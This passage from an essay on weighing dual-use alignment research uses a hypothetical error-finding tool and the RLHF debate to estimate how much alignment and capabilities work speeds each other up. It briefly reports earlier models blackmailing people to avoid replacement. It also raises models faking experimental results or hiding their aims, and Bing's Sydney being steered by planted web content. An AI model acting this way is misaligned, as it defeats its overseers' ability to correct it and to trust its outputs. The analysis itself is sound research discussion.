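Some evidence, however, suggests that different alignment tests have something in common. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026) compared OpenAI models on a large set of these tests. The average correlation between tests was only 0.107, but that was more than chance would produce.

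Their training experiment is stronger evidence. They trained two models with the same amount of computing, but replaced 5% of one model's usual training data with conversations that rewarded traits such as honesty and caution. That model did better on 44 of 53 alignment tests, and its average score across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points higher. In another experiment, the replacement data covered only health, yet the model improved on 17 of 19 tests unrelated to health. One change in training can therefore improve many parts of alignment at once, even though alignment may not be a single quantity.

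The error-finder's team could copy this design by training two models with equal computing power, using the tool for only one, and giving both a wide range of alignment and capabilities tests. This would avoid the main weakness of comparing unrelated models, and the team could publish the results without combining them into one score.

### Whether today's progress carries over

Good results on present models may reveal little about dangerous ones. *Product Alignment is not Superintelligence Alignment* (2026) argues that "alignment" originally meant building minds that would remain safe if they became far more capable than humans. AI companies now mostly use it for the easier task of making products do roughly what people ask. They make progress on that task by running experiments and correcting mistakes, which could fail if the model understood the experiment and faked the results, or if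 a single mistake was irreversible. The post accepts that work on products may help, but maintains that developers will eventually have to solve a different problem.

Hubinger considered most models of late 2025 pretty well aligned but was still very worried. People could read what those models were doing and judge whether it was acceptable, which will be impossible with systems much smarter than their overseers. Misaligned models had also been easy to catch, partly because they wrote out their bad intentions in their reasoning. Hubinger worried most about training models to pursue goals in the world over long periods, for example by running a company, and in the 2024 estimate this threat had a 20–25% chance of leading to catastrophe. Such training rewards gaining resources and power, and Hubinger thought developers had done very little of it so far. If so, the improvement in alignment scores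 came almost entirely from the easier problems.

Leike accepts much of this. In *Alignment is not solved*, Leike writes that many current methods won't work the same way once people can't understand what models are doing, and that this problem remains unsolved. But Leike thinks human researchers don't have to align superintelligence themselves if they can build a model that is as good as they are at alignment research and that they can trust to do it. They could check its work, because it would be working in their own field. Progress on present models would then carry over in steps, with each generation safe enough to help align the next.

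Researchers also learn from present models. Several earlier models were willing to blackmail people to avoid being replaced, and Leike reports that fairly simple additions to the training data almost eliminated this kind of behaviour, starting with Claude Sonnet 4.5. A commenter on Hubinger's essay goes further, arguing that today's systems provide evidence about the hard parts of alignment because they show that an intelligent system need not be a ruthless optimiser. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) takes a position in between, finding that models are becoming more aligned as they become more capable, but not by enough to match the higher stakes.

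Leike's reply is persuasive for research that makes the next generation of models more trustworthy. It is weaker for research that only removes visible misbehaviour, since a model that had learned to hide its aims would score just as well.

The error-finder can survive a lot of scepticism on this point. Let s be the share of its alignment unit that bears on dangerous systems. With the earlier illustrative values of a = 20 and c = 400, the days test requires

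s/20 > 1/400, so s > 0.05.

If half of the alignment unit carries over, alignment gains about 9 days and the project passes easily. At 5%, alignment gains 0.9 days, which only cancels out the 0.9 days by which dangerous AI arrives sooner, and below 5% the project fails.

The threshold is calculated as if everything else the alignment field produces is relevant to dangerous systems. If only half of it is, a is 10, and the threshold falls to 2.5%. But if only 40 of the 400 capabilities units a year affect when dangerous AI arrives, and the error-finder's unit is one of those 40, the threshold rises to 50%.

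Whether the error-finder clears the threshold depends largely on the explanations it attaches to errors. A person has to check them, so the tool is useful only while people can follow the reasoning. They could probably follow the automated researcher Leike has in mind, but not a system that reasons in ways no expert understands. Hubinger lists scalable oversight among the most important kinds of research, but wants methods that work even when no human can confirm the right answer. The team could look for early evidence by planting errors that its reviewers can't find unaided, then seeing whether the reviewers judge the solutions correctly with the tool. If the tool helps only with errors the reviewers would have found anyway, it mostly saves them time, and much less than 5% of its alignment unit may carry over.

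## Allowing for time and the order of discoveries

Even if all of the error-finder's alignment unit carries over to dangerous systems, it may not make alignment ready any sooner. The days test divides a project's alignment progress by the field's yearly output, which assumes that all alignment work is interchangeable. This assumption fails if some of the work is serial, meaning that its steps must happen in a fixed order and adding people does not shorten it. Many people can divide parallel work among themselves, but finishing it early does not help if everyone is still waiting for the serial work.

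### Soares's model of serial work

In *A note about differential technological development*, Soares supposes that aligning an AGI takes 1,000 person-years of research. Of these, 900 divide into five-year pieces that 180 people could finish in five years, though Soares thinks 1,800 people taking ten years is more realistic, with a tenth of them doing the job correctly half the time. The other 100 divide into four pieces of 25 years each. Four people can work on these at the same time, but no piece can be finished in less than 25 years.

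If n effective researchers share out the work sensibly, alignment takes about

max(25, 1,000/n) years.

Twenty people need 50 years and forty need 25, but four hundred also need 25. So a project that saves parallel work helps while the field is short of people, but not once serial work is the bottleneck.

In the earlier example, AGI was 26 years away and the serial work took 25 years, so losing two years was fatal. It would still have been fatal if the project had completed all 900 person-years of parallel work at once, even though that would be a huge gain for alignment by any count of units.

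Soares's rule of thumb is that observing how present systems behave is closer to parallel work, because many people can do it at once, while work that depends on having the right concepts is closer to serial. The error-finder marks faults in the reasoning of present models, so most of its alignment progress is probably parallel. If serial work is the bottleneck, the 18 days that alignment gained on the days test drop to zero, while dangerous AI still arrives 0.9 days sooner. No break-even rate exists in that case, because even 200 units of the same kind of alignment progress would not make up for the lost time. A theoretical project would be different if it shortened all four of the 25-year pieces, and Soares views some theoretical projects more favorably partly because their progress is more serial.

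An evaluator who doesn't know which kind of work is the bottleneck can put a probability on it. Let p be the chance that parallel work decides when alignment is ready. The project is then good on average if

p × 18 days > 0.9 days,

so p must be above 5%. If only half of the alignment unit carries over to dangerous systems, p must be above 10%. Someone could be fairly confident in Soares's picture and still approve the error-finder.

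As before, only situations where a few days matter should count towards p. Losing 0.9 days does harm when the serial work would otherwise be finished at nearly the same time as dangerous AI arrives. It may also do harm in other ways, since campaigns for a pause and other slow plans need time too.

Soares invented the figures of 100 person-years and 25 years, and nobody has measured the real ones. The argument for serial work relies mainly on the history of science. Soares doubts that anyone could have produced general relativity without spending years rebuilding the relevant concepts. Fields also tend to develop around slightly wrong ideas, which persist until a new generation has the technical skill to see the problem and is young enough to approach it differently. If alignment needs three such rounds, even a large and well-funded field could not fit them into five years.

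One commenter objected that these examples come from mathematics and theory, and that engineering is much easier to divide, as rapid technical progress in wartime suggests. Another replied that alignment is not yet an engineering problem, because nobody knows even in principle what solving it would involve. Once somebody does, many engineers could work on it at once. *How to parallelize inherently serial theory work* asks for ways to divide up the theoretical work too, while admitting that this may sound impossible. Some recent progress has needed no new theory. For example, the additions to training data that Leike credits with almost eliminating blackmail were fairly simple, though they dealt with behaviour that people could see.

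Another commenter on Soares's note pointed out that capabilities research may have a serial bottleneck too. If AGI requires a new idea about intelligence, and the error-finder saves only parallel capabilities work, then the 0.9-day loss also disappears. This offers little reassurance to anyone who expects AGI to come from larger versions of current methods, because on that view developers need few new ideas.

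### Serial work that cannot start yet

Some serial work may need models that don't exist yet. A commenter on the note gives an example from interpretability. People can't make sense of the visual features that a small network learns when trained to read handwritten digits, but they can mostly understand the features of a much larger network trained on ordinary photographs. Researchers with only the small network would have had little to study, however many years they had.

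Suppose a suitable model arrives at time M, the serial work then takes L years, and dangerous AI arrives at time D. Alignment's lead is

D − (M + L).

If a project brings M and D forward by the same amount, the lead does not change. The error-finder's 0.9-day speedup would then take no time away from serial work, which would also start 0.9 days earlier. The project would help only if it brought the useful model forward by more than it brought dangerous AI forward. For any serial work that researchers could start today, M has already passed, so the whole loss remains.

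Soares anticipates this reply in an imagined conversation with a researcher who works on capabilities so that alignment researchers will have an artificial mind to study. The researcher promises to stop when AI gets close to being dangerous. Soares answers that little time would be left by then, because others would make the same discoveries, the field tends to publish its key insights, and security is poor, so one person's willingness to stop would not keep D fixed.

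The reply has probably become weaker since 2022. Researchers now have far more capable models to study, and they still have unanswered questions about them. An evaluator should expect a team that relies on this defence to name a question that researchers can answer only with models more capable than today's.

### Whether a late month is worth more

The imagined researcher also argues that talented people will take alignment more seriously when dangerous AI is close, and that funding will follow. The final few years would therefore contain far more research than the years before them. If 1,000 people work on alignment now and 10,000 do so at the end, one month at the end provides as many person-months as ten months now. It might then be worth giving up several months now to gain one later.

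This is right for parallel work, but a late month gives no more time for serial work than an early one. The argument also makes the error-finder's alignment progress look less valuable. If ten times as many people will soon be available, the field could easily have done later most of the parallel work that the tool saves today.

A capabilities project would also need some way to create the late month. The commenter who tried to value the final period of development suggested keeping the systems in use close to the limit of what is technically possible, which would leave less room for a sudden jump at the end. Another asked why such research wouldn't bring the end of the period forward as much as the beginning. A third thought there would be no such period, because people would build superintelligence before they understood its basic form.

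Suppose the error-finder uses up 0.9 days now and adds 0.3 days to the final period. The exchange is then worthwhile only if a late day is worth more than three early ones. That seems possible, but the evaluator would need some reason to expect the extra 0.3 days. A general hope that progress will be smoother is not enough, because a tool that helps developers train better models may well speed up the final period too.

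### Whether AI labour shortens serial work

AI systems could add a vast number of workers to the alignment field, but extra workers don't speed up work that must be done in sequence. To speed up that work, AI would have to make each step faster or find a route with fewer steps.

Mathematics offers the clearest evidence that it can. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes a computer-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of finite systems of symmetry. About 100 mathematicians wrote the original proof, which fills some 15,000 pages. Staff at Axiom Math, an AI company, directed dozens of AI agents that rewrote it in 24 days in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. In Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*, Claude agents took 11 days to do a job that mathematicians had expected to take years.

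*FormaTheoria* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a better idea of how much of such work is serial. The project used AI agents to formalise several large parts of the same classification. One of its main theorems, the Bender–Suzuki theorem, rests on 30,298 definitions and theorems written for the project. Half of these depend on at most two layers of other project results, but the longest chain leading to the Bender–Suzuki theorem has 458 steps. One stretch of 19 levels has only one result at each level, which suggests that the work there was almost entirely serial.

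The project took about seven months, so the agents averaged less than half a day per step on the longest chain. A human team had spent six years on a computer-checked proof of the odd order theorem, which is only one part of what Nie and colleagues completed. The comparison is rough because the two projects used different languages and libraries, but it suggests that AI labour can reduce the time a long chain of reasoning takes by making every step quicker.

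Extra agents helped much less. On another theorem, running up to ten provers at once instead of one cut the time from 51.4 hours to 12.3. Ten workers were therefore only 4.2 times as fast as one, and they used 46% more computing, measured in the amount of text the models processed. Amdahl's law, a standard formula for parallel computing, gives a rough idea of the limit. If a share s of a job is serial, n workers can speed it up by a factor of

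1 / (s + (1 − s)/n).

With ten workers and a factor of 4.2, s is about 15%, so no number of provers could have made the job more than about 6.5 times as fast.

These results are still a poor guide to alignment. The agents were mostly translating proofs that people had already found, so the slow, serial discoveries had been made decades earlier. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues say in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* that Axiom gave its agents an initial blueprint. Although the agents had to go beyond the published record in places, and Axiom reports 34 noteworthy deviations and a new result in group theory, they knew from the beginning what they were trying to prove.

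A known plan also makes serial work easier to divide. Once somebody has written down what each theorem says, one agent can prove a late theorem while another is still proving the earlier ones it relies on. Anthropic reports that its agents failed at first because they lost track of the project, and succeeded after they began using a shared map of theorem statements, which let several of them work in parallel. Alignment researchers can't assign later steps to anyone because they don't know what those steps are.

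AI's work in mathematics now goes beyond known proofs. Anthropic contrasts its own checking work with recent AI-driven work on the Riemann hypothesis, which produced new mathematics. This is serious evidence that AI can do more than speed up routine steps. But mathematicians have had a precise statement of the Riemann hypothesis since 1859, and they can recognise a correct proof. The serial work that worries Soares comes earlier, when people are still trying to find the right question.

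Alignment also has nothing like Lean to catch mistakes. A participant in the discussion of Soares's note observed that nobody can settle by deduction whether a system is aligned, even if proving theorems helps people understand the subject. An AI doing alignment research could go through 400 steps of an argument in a week, and people might need years to notice that the third step was wrong.

Even in mathematics, Lean doesn't check whether a formal statement matches the meaning of its source. When Nie and colleagues had agents translate ten statements without review, only six translations were faithful. All ten were faithful once a second AI reviewed them against an improved checklist, but people had to judge the results. In alignment, saying precisely what people want from an AI system is a large part of the problem. A comment on *Differential acceleration of alignment relevant capabilities*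 suggests that philosophy may need some skills that don't help with mathematics, and deciding what goals to give an AI is partly a philosophical problem.

AI labour will therefore probably shorten some serial work far more than the rest. Suppose that 20 of Soares's 25 years consist of reasoning that AI can do 20 times as fast, and the other five consist of waiting for experiments and for people to judge ideas that no program can check. The total falls to six years, five of which are work that AI doesn't speed up. The same labour speeds up capabilities research, so alignment benefits only if AI shortens alignment work by more than it shortens capabilities work.

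If AI will soon do parallel alignment work cheaply, the work that the error-finder saves today is worth less than 18 days. But by helping people catch mistakes in an AI's reasoning, the tool might let them trust AI with some of the serial work, and the research this made possible could be worth much more than 18 days.

### What a result unlocks

*Some background for reasoning about dual-use alignment research* models this with a technology tree, a diagram in which each discovery makes others possible. Players unlock a technology faster when they already have more of what it depends on. Some technologies are forms of superintelligent AI, either safe (yellow) or dangerous (red), and the hastiest researchers start building either kind as soon as anyone unlocks it. The aim is for humanity to reach a safe one first.

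The game would be easy if everyone had that aim, but some players want to discover as much as possible, some want the green technologies that make money, and some want the nearest superintelligence of either colour. The post calls a technology good if receiving it for free would improve the chances of reaching yellow first, and bad if it would lower them. Those chances depend on the state of the game and what the other players are likely to do, so the same technology can be good at one time and bad at another.

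A small tree with invented numbers shows how. Suppose a safe design needs the error-finder and a theory of how models acquire goals, followed by two more years of work. A dangerous design needs the error-finder and agents that can work alone for months, followed by three more years of work. If the error-finder, the theory and the agents are ready in years E, T and A, then

safe design ready = max(E, T) + 2

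dangerous design ready = max(E, A) + 3.

The table compares releasing the error-finder now with releasing it in year 8.

| Other research | Error-finder released | Safe design ready | Dangerous design ready | Lead of safe design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theory in year 1, agents in year 6 | Now | Year 3 | Year 9 | 6 years |
| Theory in year 1, agents in year 6 | Year 8 | Year 10 | Year 11 | 1 year |
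| Theory in year 6, agents in year 1 | Now | Year 8 | Year 4 | −4 years |
| Theory in year 6, agents in year 1 | Year 8 | Year 10 | Year 11 | 1 year |

If the theory comes first, releasing the error-finder now increases the safe design's lead from one year to six. If the agents come first, the same release lets the dangerous design arrive four years before the safe one. The error-finder would earn the same score in units in both cases, but releasing it now helps whichever design has its other part ready first, because that design then lacks only the error-finder.

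The tree also shows that the team should hold the error-finder back until the theory is ready, if it can. The agents are ready in year 1 and the theory in year 6, so releasing the error-finder in year 5 would make the two designs arrive together. Releasing it in year 6 would give the safe design a one-year lead, and waiting longer would not increase that lead.

That condition may be hard to meet. The post on dual-use research accepts that secrecy has some uses, especially near the end of the game, but argues that hoarded discoveries quickly lose value. Its author expects disagreement on this point, and also thinks refusing all dual-use research would be a mistake unless every path to a yellow technology unlocked a red one much earlier.

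Nobody can draw the real tree with any confidence, so the post suggests two questions to help researchers imagine the next few steps. Would other people like to use the result, and how could they use it for purposes unrelated to alignment? The author worries less about alignment research that makes existing products 5% better than about research that helps unlock entirely new capabilities.

Developers would certainly want the error-finder. If it only improves products they already sell, the harm is probably close to the 0.9 days in the simple calculation. But long tasks often fail because an early mistake spoils everything after it, and a reliable error-finder might be what agents need to work alone for months. The team should find out what prevents agents from doing this before it releases the tool. If undetected errors are the obstacle, the 0.9-day estimate is far too low.

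## Estimating what would have happened anyway

Under the days test, the error-finder gets credit for everything it contains, but if another group was about to release much the same tool, the team's version would change very little. An evaluator should therefore count only progress that would not have happened otherwise. The same applies to harm, since a project does no damage by making a capabilities advance that developers would have made in the same week without it.

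Let f_A be the share of the alignment result that is additional, and f_C the share of the capabilities result. Alignment's lead then changes by

f_A × g_A/a − f_C × g_C/c years.

With one unit on each side, a = 20 and c = 400, the error-finder does good if f_A is more than a twentieth of f_C. If both shares are 10%, alignment gains 1.7 days instead of 17, but the project still passes. Correcting for what would have happened anyway changes the verdict only if the alignment result is much less additional than the capabilities result.

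The shares measure how much work the project saves other people. Suppose a company has done 90% of the work on its own error-finder when the team publishes. Publication saves the company the remaining 10%, and its engineers move on to something else a little sooner, so 10% of the capabilities unit is additional. A share can also be greater than one. If investors put new money into AI because of the tool, it causes more capabilities progress than it provides directly.

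An evaluator can't observe either share, because nobody can see how the same years would have gone without the project. The evaluator has to estimate whether others would have found the capability gain, whether others would have found the alignment gain, and whether someone else would have taken the researcher's job. These answers can differ. For example, a company may be close to building a tool that filters training data while nobody is working on explanations that an overseer can check. A researcher may also be easy to replace on a project that nobody else would have started.

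### What RLHF added to GPT-3

RLHF is a useful case because a researcher who helped develop it has publicly estimated how much harm it did, and critics have responded with their own estimates.

*InstructionCP* (2024), a paper on adapting language models to new languages, lists the method's three components. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train a model to imitate good answers. They then train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answers people will prefer. Finally, they use reinforcement learning to adjust the first model towards answers that the reward model scores highly.

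OpenAI applied this to GPT-3, its large language model of the time, and called the result InstructGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reported that people preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. At equal size, they preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time. The small model was much better at doing what users asked, which is what a paying customer notices, even though it did not know more than the large one.

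Without RLHF, though, developers would have tried other ways to make GPT-3 useful, so plain GPT-3 is the wrong baseline for judging what RLHF added. One easy way is to put a few examples of good answers in the prompt. When the researchers did this for GPT-3, the preference for InstructGPT fell from 85% to 71%. Developers could also have stopped after supervised fine-tuning, the first step of RLHF. The additional capability gain is whatever RLHF achieved beyond the best of these substitutes, and it lasts only until someone else would have developed RLHF.

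### Whether others would have developed it

Paul Christiano worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 and defends the decision to do so in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (2023). He argues that RLHF was not very important to AI companies' profits at the time, because imitation learning worked nearly as well and cruder fixes could deal with obvious problems. He expected RLHF to matter more as models improved, but by then somebody would also be more certain to develop it. His "wild" guess was that this work, together with early language-model training at OpenAI, sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent over the period and brought powerful AI a few days closer.

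One commenter objected to this defence that if others would have developed RLHF anyway, the work made no difference to alignment either, and if they would not have, it did harm through its effect on capabilities. Christiano replied that doing things sooner matters, and is the main effect of most work in science and engineering. If RLHF did speed up capabilities, that harm has to be weighed against the benefits and doesn't settle the matter alone. The reply is right, but anyone who counts an earlier start as a benefit for alignment also has to count the earlier start for capabilities as a harm.

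*Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* disputes the claim that others would soon have done the same. Few machine learning researchers worked at the cutting edge, and before ChatGPT they were under little commercial pressure, so good ideas could go unused for a long time. The post's example is chain-of-thought prompting, asking a model to write out its reasoning before it answers. A small group around the game AI Dungeon knew about this for a few years before it became widely known. A reply in the comments attributes the delay to the models, saying the technique only became useful once they were capable enough. If that is right, the field lost almost no time by not using the idea sooner.

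The estimate also depends on who the "others" are. A critic in the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* pointed out that no other lab focused on capabilities had set up its own RLHF pipeline, apart from Anthropic, where many of the same people now worked. Christiano believed that John Schulman's team at OpenAI had built ChatGPT and would have used RLHF or something equally good anyway. The critic answered that Schulman also cared about safety, and might not have worked on RLHF if Christiano had argued forcefully that it would help commercialise AI.

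If each of three safety teams would have developed a method without the other two, no single team adds much, but together they are responsible for the whole method. A researcher deciding alone can reasonably treat the other teams' plans as fixed, but a funder who supports all three should count as replacements only those who would do the work whatever the funder decided. The same applies to the argument, made in the 2026 debate over training AI systems to help with alignment, that companies would find general training techniques anyway.

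### Whether an early gain grows

*Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* also argues that progress compounds, so that a slight gain now could bring catastrophe significantly sooner. A commenter showed that this does not follow from ordinary exponential growth. Suppose capability C grows at a constant rate k:

dC/dt = kC, so C(t) = C₀e^(kt).

A discovery that multiplies capability by 1 + x brings every later level of capability forward by

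ln(1 + x)/k years.

If capability doubles every year, a 1% gain made now or in ten years saves about 5 days, which is how long the rest of the field would have needed to make the same gain. The commenter added that the "small" increase in the post's graph was worth between a third and a half of the time left before catastrophe.

If a discovery instead raises the growth rate by 1%, it shortens the remaining time by about 1%, as with the 1% rise in capabilities output considered earlier. That is about 36 days if dangerous AI is ten years away. Attracting new investment is probably the most important way a single result could raise the growth rate.

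Some of the lost time may be regained later. Another commenter on the post suggested that making AI look a year more advanced now might bring dangerous AI forward by only half a year, because building computing capacity, training people and developing products also take time. But a commenter from AI Impacts, a research group that studies technological progress, had preliminary data on AI and other technologies that suggested otherwise. If progress follows an underlying trend, it should slow after a large advance until the trend catches up. In the data, large advances seemed to have no effect on the later rate of progress, so the gains were apparently permanent. The dataset was small, and nobody had analysed it rigorously.

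### The investment that followed ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT, a free chatbot, in November 2022. By January 2023 it had an estimated 100 million monthly users, and analysts at the bank UBS could not recall a consumer internet app that had grown faster.

The critic in the comments on Christiano's post thought RLHF was almost the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3. In the critic's view, ChatGPT set off a race between Google and Microsoft and had roughly the same effect as $10 billion of extra investment in capabilities research. The critic attributed at least half of that effect to RLHF.

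Christiano replied that the underlying model had improved a great deal since GPT-3, and that ChatGPT also succeeded because it was easy to use and the public could talk to it directly. He thought that training it on good examples of dialogue, without reinforcement learning, would have had a very similar effect. He added that people had been underestimating language models for some time and would have realized this sooner or later, probably when OpenAI released GPT-4. He therefore preferred to ask how many dollars of investment ChatGPT had brought forward, and by how long.

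They also argued about how to divide the credit. Christiano objected that if GPT-3, Google's decisions, the existence of OpenAI and many other causes each received as much credit as ChatGPT, the total would far exceed the actual variation in AI investment. Christiano then pointed out that this objection was wrong to add up the effects, because for independent causes the variances add up instead. If investment has a standard deviation of $100 billion, a hundred independent causes could each have a typical effect of $10 billion, because 100 × 10² = 100².

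The gap narrowed once the critic explained that total AI investment in 2023 might be $200–500 billion. The $10 billion was then an increase of only 2–5%, which Christiano was probably happy to accept. Another commenter considered the total inflated and guessed about $50 billion for the major companies, which would make the same $10 billion a much larger share. The two still disagreed about what the money would do:

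| | Christiano | The critic |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's success without RLHF | Very similar, with supervised training on good dialogues | Less than half as great |
| How much sooner AGI arrives because OpenAI released ChatGPT | 1–4 weeks | 8–16 weeks |
| Main reason for the estimate | A few percent more investment has a modest effect | The new money aims more directly at AGI, and more companies are racing |

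On the critic's figures, RLHF is responsible for at least 4–8 weeks. If RLHF accounted for a tenth of ChatGPT's effect, an illustrative figure in line with Christiano's account, it would be responsible for less than three days.

Both sets of numbers are guesses, and Christiano had not thought about the 1–4 week figure for long. But they show that a side effect on investment can be much larger than the technical advance that causes it, and counting papers or benchmark points would miss that effect.

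### Evidence that could separate the two accounts

The most direct test would be to train two versions of one base model, spending the same amount on supervised training for one as on RLHF for the other, and see which version customers would pay for. OpenAI came close to running this test by accident. It trained text-davinci-002 on the outputs human reviewers had rated highest, and text-davinci-003 with reinforcement learning against a reward model. Christiano had seen comparisons that suggested a real but modest difference between them. One commenter had found text-davinci-002 unimpressive in conversation and ChatGPT clearly better.

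The comparison has two weaknesses. OpenAI may have used different data for the two models, which would exaggerate the effect of RLHF if text-davinci-003 had the better data. Text-davinci-002 also learned from human ratings, so a small difference between the two models doesn't show that human feedback was unimportant.

Ordinary use may also be the wrong thing to measure, because a company worried about its reputation wants to know what its chatbot will do when people try to make it misbehave. The critic pointed to Sydney, the early version of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, notorious for hostile replies. The critic relied on an outside guess that Microsoft had trained Sydney without RLHF, and concluded that RLHF made the difference between a viable product and an unviable one. Another participant thought Microsoft had simply trained it badly, since Sydney repeated itself in ways that older models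 trained without RLHF did not. Sydney could also search the web, and users planted material there to influence it. Its bad behavior therefore had several possible causes and is weak evidence for any one of them.

In *Transcript of Sam Altman's interview touching on AI safety*, Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, recalls that outside developers had access to ChatGPT's model for about ten months before OpenAI made the chatbot. He says OpenAI kept encouraging them to build something like it, but nobody quite did. This supports Christiano's claim that much of ChatGPT's impact came from the way OpenAI presented it, because the model alone had not caused an investment boom. But it also supports the critics' broader point that an opportunity can be available to everyone and still go unused. A commenter added that OpenAI had long prohibited most interesting uses of chatbots, which may be why nobody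 took the opportunity.

If engineers with no connection to AI safety had begun work on a similar method before they heard of OpenAI's, that would be better evidence that RLHF would have been developed anyway. Later alternatives can't show this, because their designers already knew that RLHF worked and so had much less to discover. *InstructionCP* describes several from 2023 and 2024 that train a model on human preferences without necessarily learning a separate reward function. Company records from before 2022 would be more informative, as would spending plans that Google and Microsoft made before ChatGPT appeared.

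The evidence so far makes it fairly likely that somebody would have developed RLHF or a good substitute within a few years. It gives little indication of whether that would have taken three months or two years, and the size of the harm depends mainly on that delay.

### Whether the alignment gain was additional

If RLHF would have been developed anyway, most of its direct alignment benefit would have come anyway too. Christiano accepts this and bases his case for the work on what starting early let researchers do next. They could study how the basic method fails in real systems, and more ambitious proposals use many of the same parts. In one such proposal, debate, AI systems argue against each other to help a human judge evaluate answers that would otherwise be too hard to check.

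However, the early start was less useful than Christiano had hoped. Most of the follow-up work did not go well with GPT-3 and seems to have started working only with later models. Christiano had expected interesting results from models that turned out to be about a hundred times too small. Researchers could have waited for somebody else to develop RLHF and meanwhile worked on approaches that suited small models. Christiano considers this the most compelling argument against the work's impact.

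*Dual useness is a ratio* reports a more basic criticism: RLHF helps a lot with the kind of alignment a company needs to sell a product, but not much with the kind needed to stop a superintelligence from killing everyone. If so, the alignment gain was small even if it would not have happened otherwise. Commercial alignment is also the kind that companies are most likely to fund on their own.

In *AMA Paul Christiano alignment researcher*, an earlier question-and-answer session, Christiano said that people who make a serious effort to do good should typically worry much more about their work not mattering than about it being harmful. The error-finder is an example of why this can be true. Its alignment unit is worth 18 days and its capabilities unit 0.9 days, so an error of five percentage points in f_A changes the result by as much as moving f_C from 0 to 100%. Unless the tool could attract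 substantial new investment, an evaluator should spend most of the available time finding out who else is working on the alignment side.

### How much the safety field speeds up capabilities

In a comment on the Altman interview, Christiano also estimated the effect of safety research as a whole. If 10% of researchers worked on safety and none of them worried about capabilities externalities, Christiano wrote, they would speed up overall progress by less than 1%. Even 10% more people working directly on capabilities would add perhaps 3%, because researchers get in each other's way and progress also depends on computing power. Safety researchers would add less because they aren't trying to speed up progress.

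A comment on *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* turns similar reasoning into a formula. The harm from capabilities externalities, as a fraction of the value of safety work, is roughly

A × B × C.

A is safety researchers' share of all AI researchers, which the comment puts at 1–10%. B is how much they speed up capabilities, as a share of how much they could if they worked on capabilities directly. The comment's guess is 10%. C is the harm of speeding up capabilities by a month divided by the benefit of speeding up safety research by a month. The comment sets this at 10, which is much harsher than the days test, where the two are equal. The product is 1–10%, so the benefit of safety work is at least ten times its harm.

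The weakest assumption is B. The comment itself says that other people in AI safety seem to put it at about 100%, or as high as ten times that for good alignment work. At 100%, the harm is 10–100% of the benefit, and at ten times that, the harm at least equals the benefit. Alignment researchers' focus on very advanced systems is some reason to think B is above 10%. But a participant in the RLHF discussion pointed out that ordinary language researchers at Google invented the transformer, the design behind modern language models. OpenAI's work on generative pre-training, which taught these models to predict large amounts of text, was also unrelated to alignment.

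An average for the whole field is also a poor guide to a project that might be an exception. Christiano estimates that the whole field's effect on progress is less than 1%, but guessed that one person's work at OpenAI, including the language-model training, had sped up progress by a few tenths of a percent. Both figures can be right only if a few people and projects account for much of the total. Suppose 1,000 safety projects together speed up a year's progress by 1%, and one project accounts for half of that. That project brings dangerous AI forward by nearly two days, while each of the others brings it forward by less than three minutes. Christiano says that evaluators should look at the facts in each case.

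The estimate also implies that an equal trade is unusual. One percent of a year's 400 capabilities units is 4 units, or 0.2 for each of the alignment field's 20 units. The error-finder produces five times as much capabilities progress per unit of alignment, even before counting investment. Saying that safety research hardly affects capabilities therefore doesn't defend the error-finder, because that claim is about the average project and the project's own scores put it well above average.

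### Whether someone else would take the job

A researcher who declines a job doesn't necessarily stop the work. *Stop boycotting alignment roles!* (Halberstadt, 2026) therefore argues that people should not refuse or resign from alignment positions at leading AI companies merely because they doubt that prosaic alignment does good. Many talented engineers want to work at Anthropic or Google DeepMind. It argues that if one person refuses, someone just as good will accept, and the replacement will not care about the risk of human extinction. The refusal would then leave the company's pace unchanged and give the job to someone with less reason to choose research that might still work on superintelligence. Halberstadt adds that employees have more influence than outsiders, and that a resignation attracts more attention than a refusal to apply. The post recommends that people state publicly, before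 they start, what would make them leave.

RationalElf, a commenter, replied that this argument ought to make people more willing to boycott the roles. If a replacement will do the job equally well, a person who cares about safety can work elsewhere without worrying that alignment teams will be short of talent. RationalElf mentioned METR, which evaluates AI models, and Encode, a policy organisation, as places that probably reduce more risk per person than most companies' alignment teams. Both organisations also struggle to find staff, and only people who care about the risk are likely to fill their posts.

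RationalElf didn't believe the premise. Companies sometimes leave alignment roles empty or fill them with noticeably weaker candidates. Halberstadt answered that this matters only to applicants who are significantly better than the person who would replace them, and that the post was for people who would otherwise work outside AI safety. Halberstadt's own alternative was an ordinary software job. Even an equally talented replacement might work on different things, such as getting the current model ready for release.

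Most of the disagreement disappears once we specify the applicant's alternative. Suppose a new member of the error-finder team would add 0.2 units of alignment and 0.2 of capabilities, while a replacement with more interest in products would add 0.1 of alignment and 0.25 of capabilities. Taking the job then adds 0.1 units of alignment and removes 0.05 units of capabilities, which improves alignment's lead by about 1.9 days. That is better than an ordinary software job that affects neither field. But if the applicant could add 0.15 units of alignment at an organisation that would otherwise leave the post empty, the gain would be 2.7 days, so the applicant should go there instead. If the replacement would do the same work on the team, taking the job adds nothing.

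This leaves out what the replacement does after losing the job. An engineer who wanted to work at a leading AI company may well join its capabilities team instead, which removes some of the advantage. Halberstadt also recognises that the argument could justify taking a job in frontier capabilities research. The post's tentative answer is that such research is obviously bad while prosaic alignment is borderline, so the benefits of being inside the company justify only the alignment job. Replaceability therefore can't justify a very harmful project, even if each person on it is easy to replace.

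### Two estimates for the error-finder

Suppose several companies are about to finish tools that find errors in training data, but these give only a score, with no explanation that a person could check. Another safety group is working on explanations and has done about half the work. The evaluator might decide that 50% of the error-finder's alignment unit and 10% of its capabilities unit would not have happened otherwise. Alignment is then ready about 9.1 days sooner and dangerous AI arrives about 0.1 days sooner, for a net gain of about 9 days.

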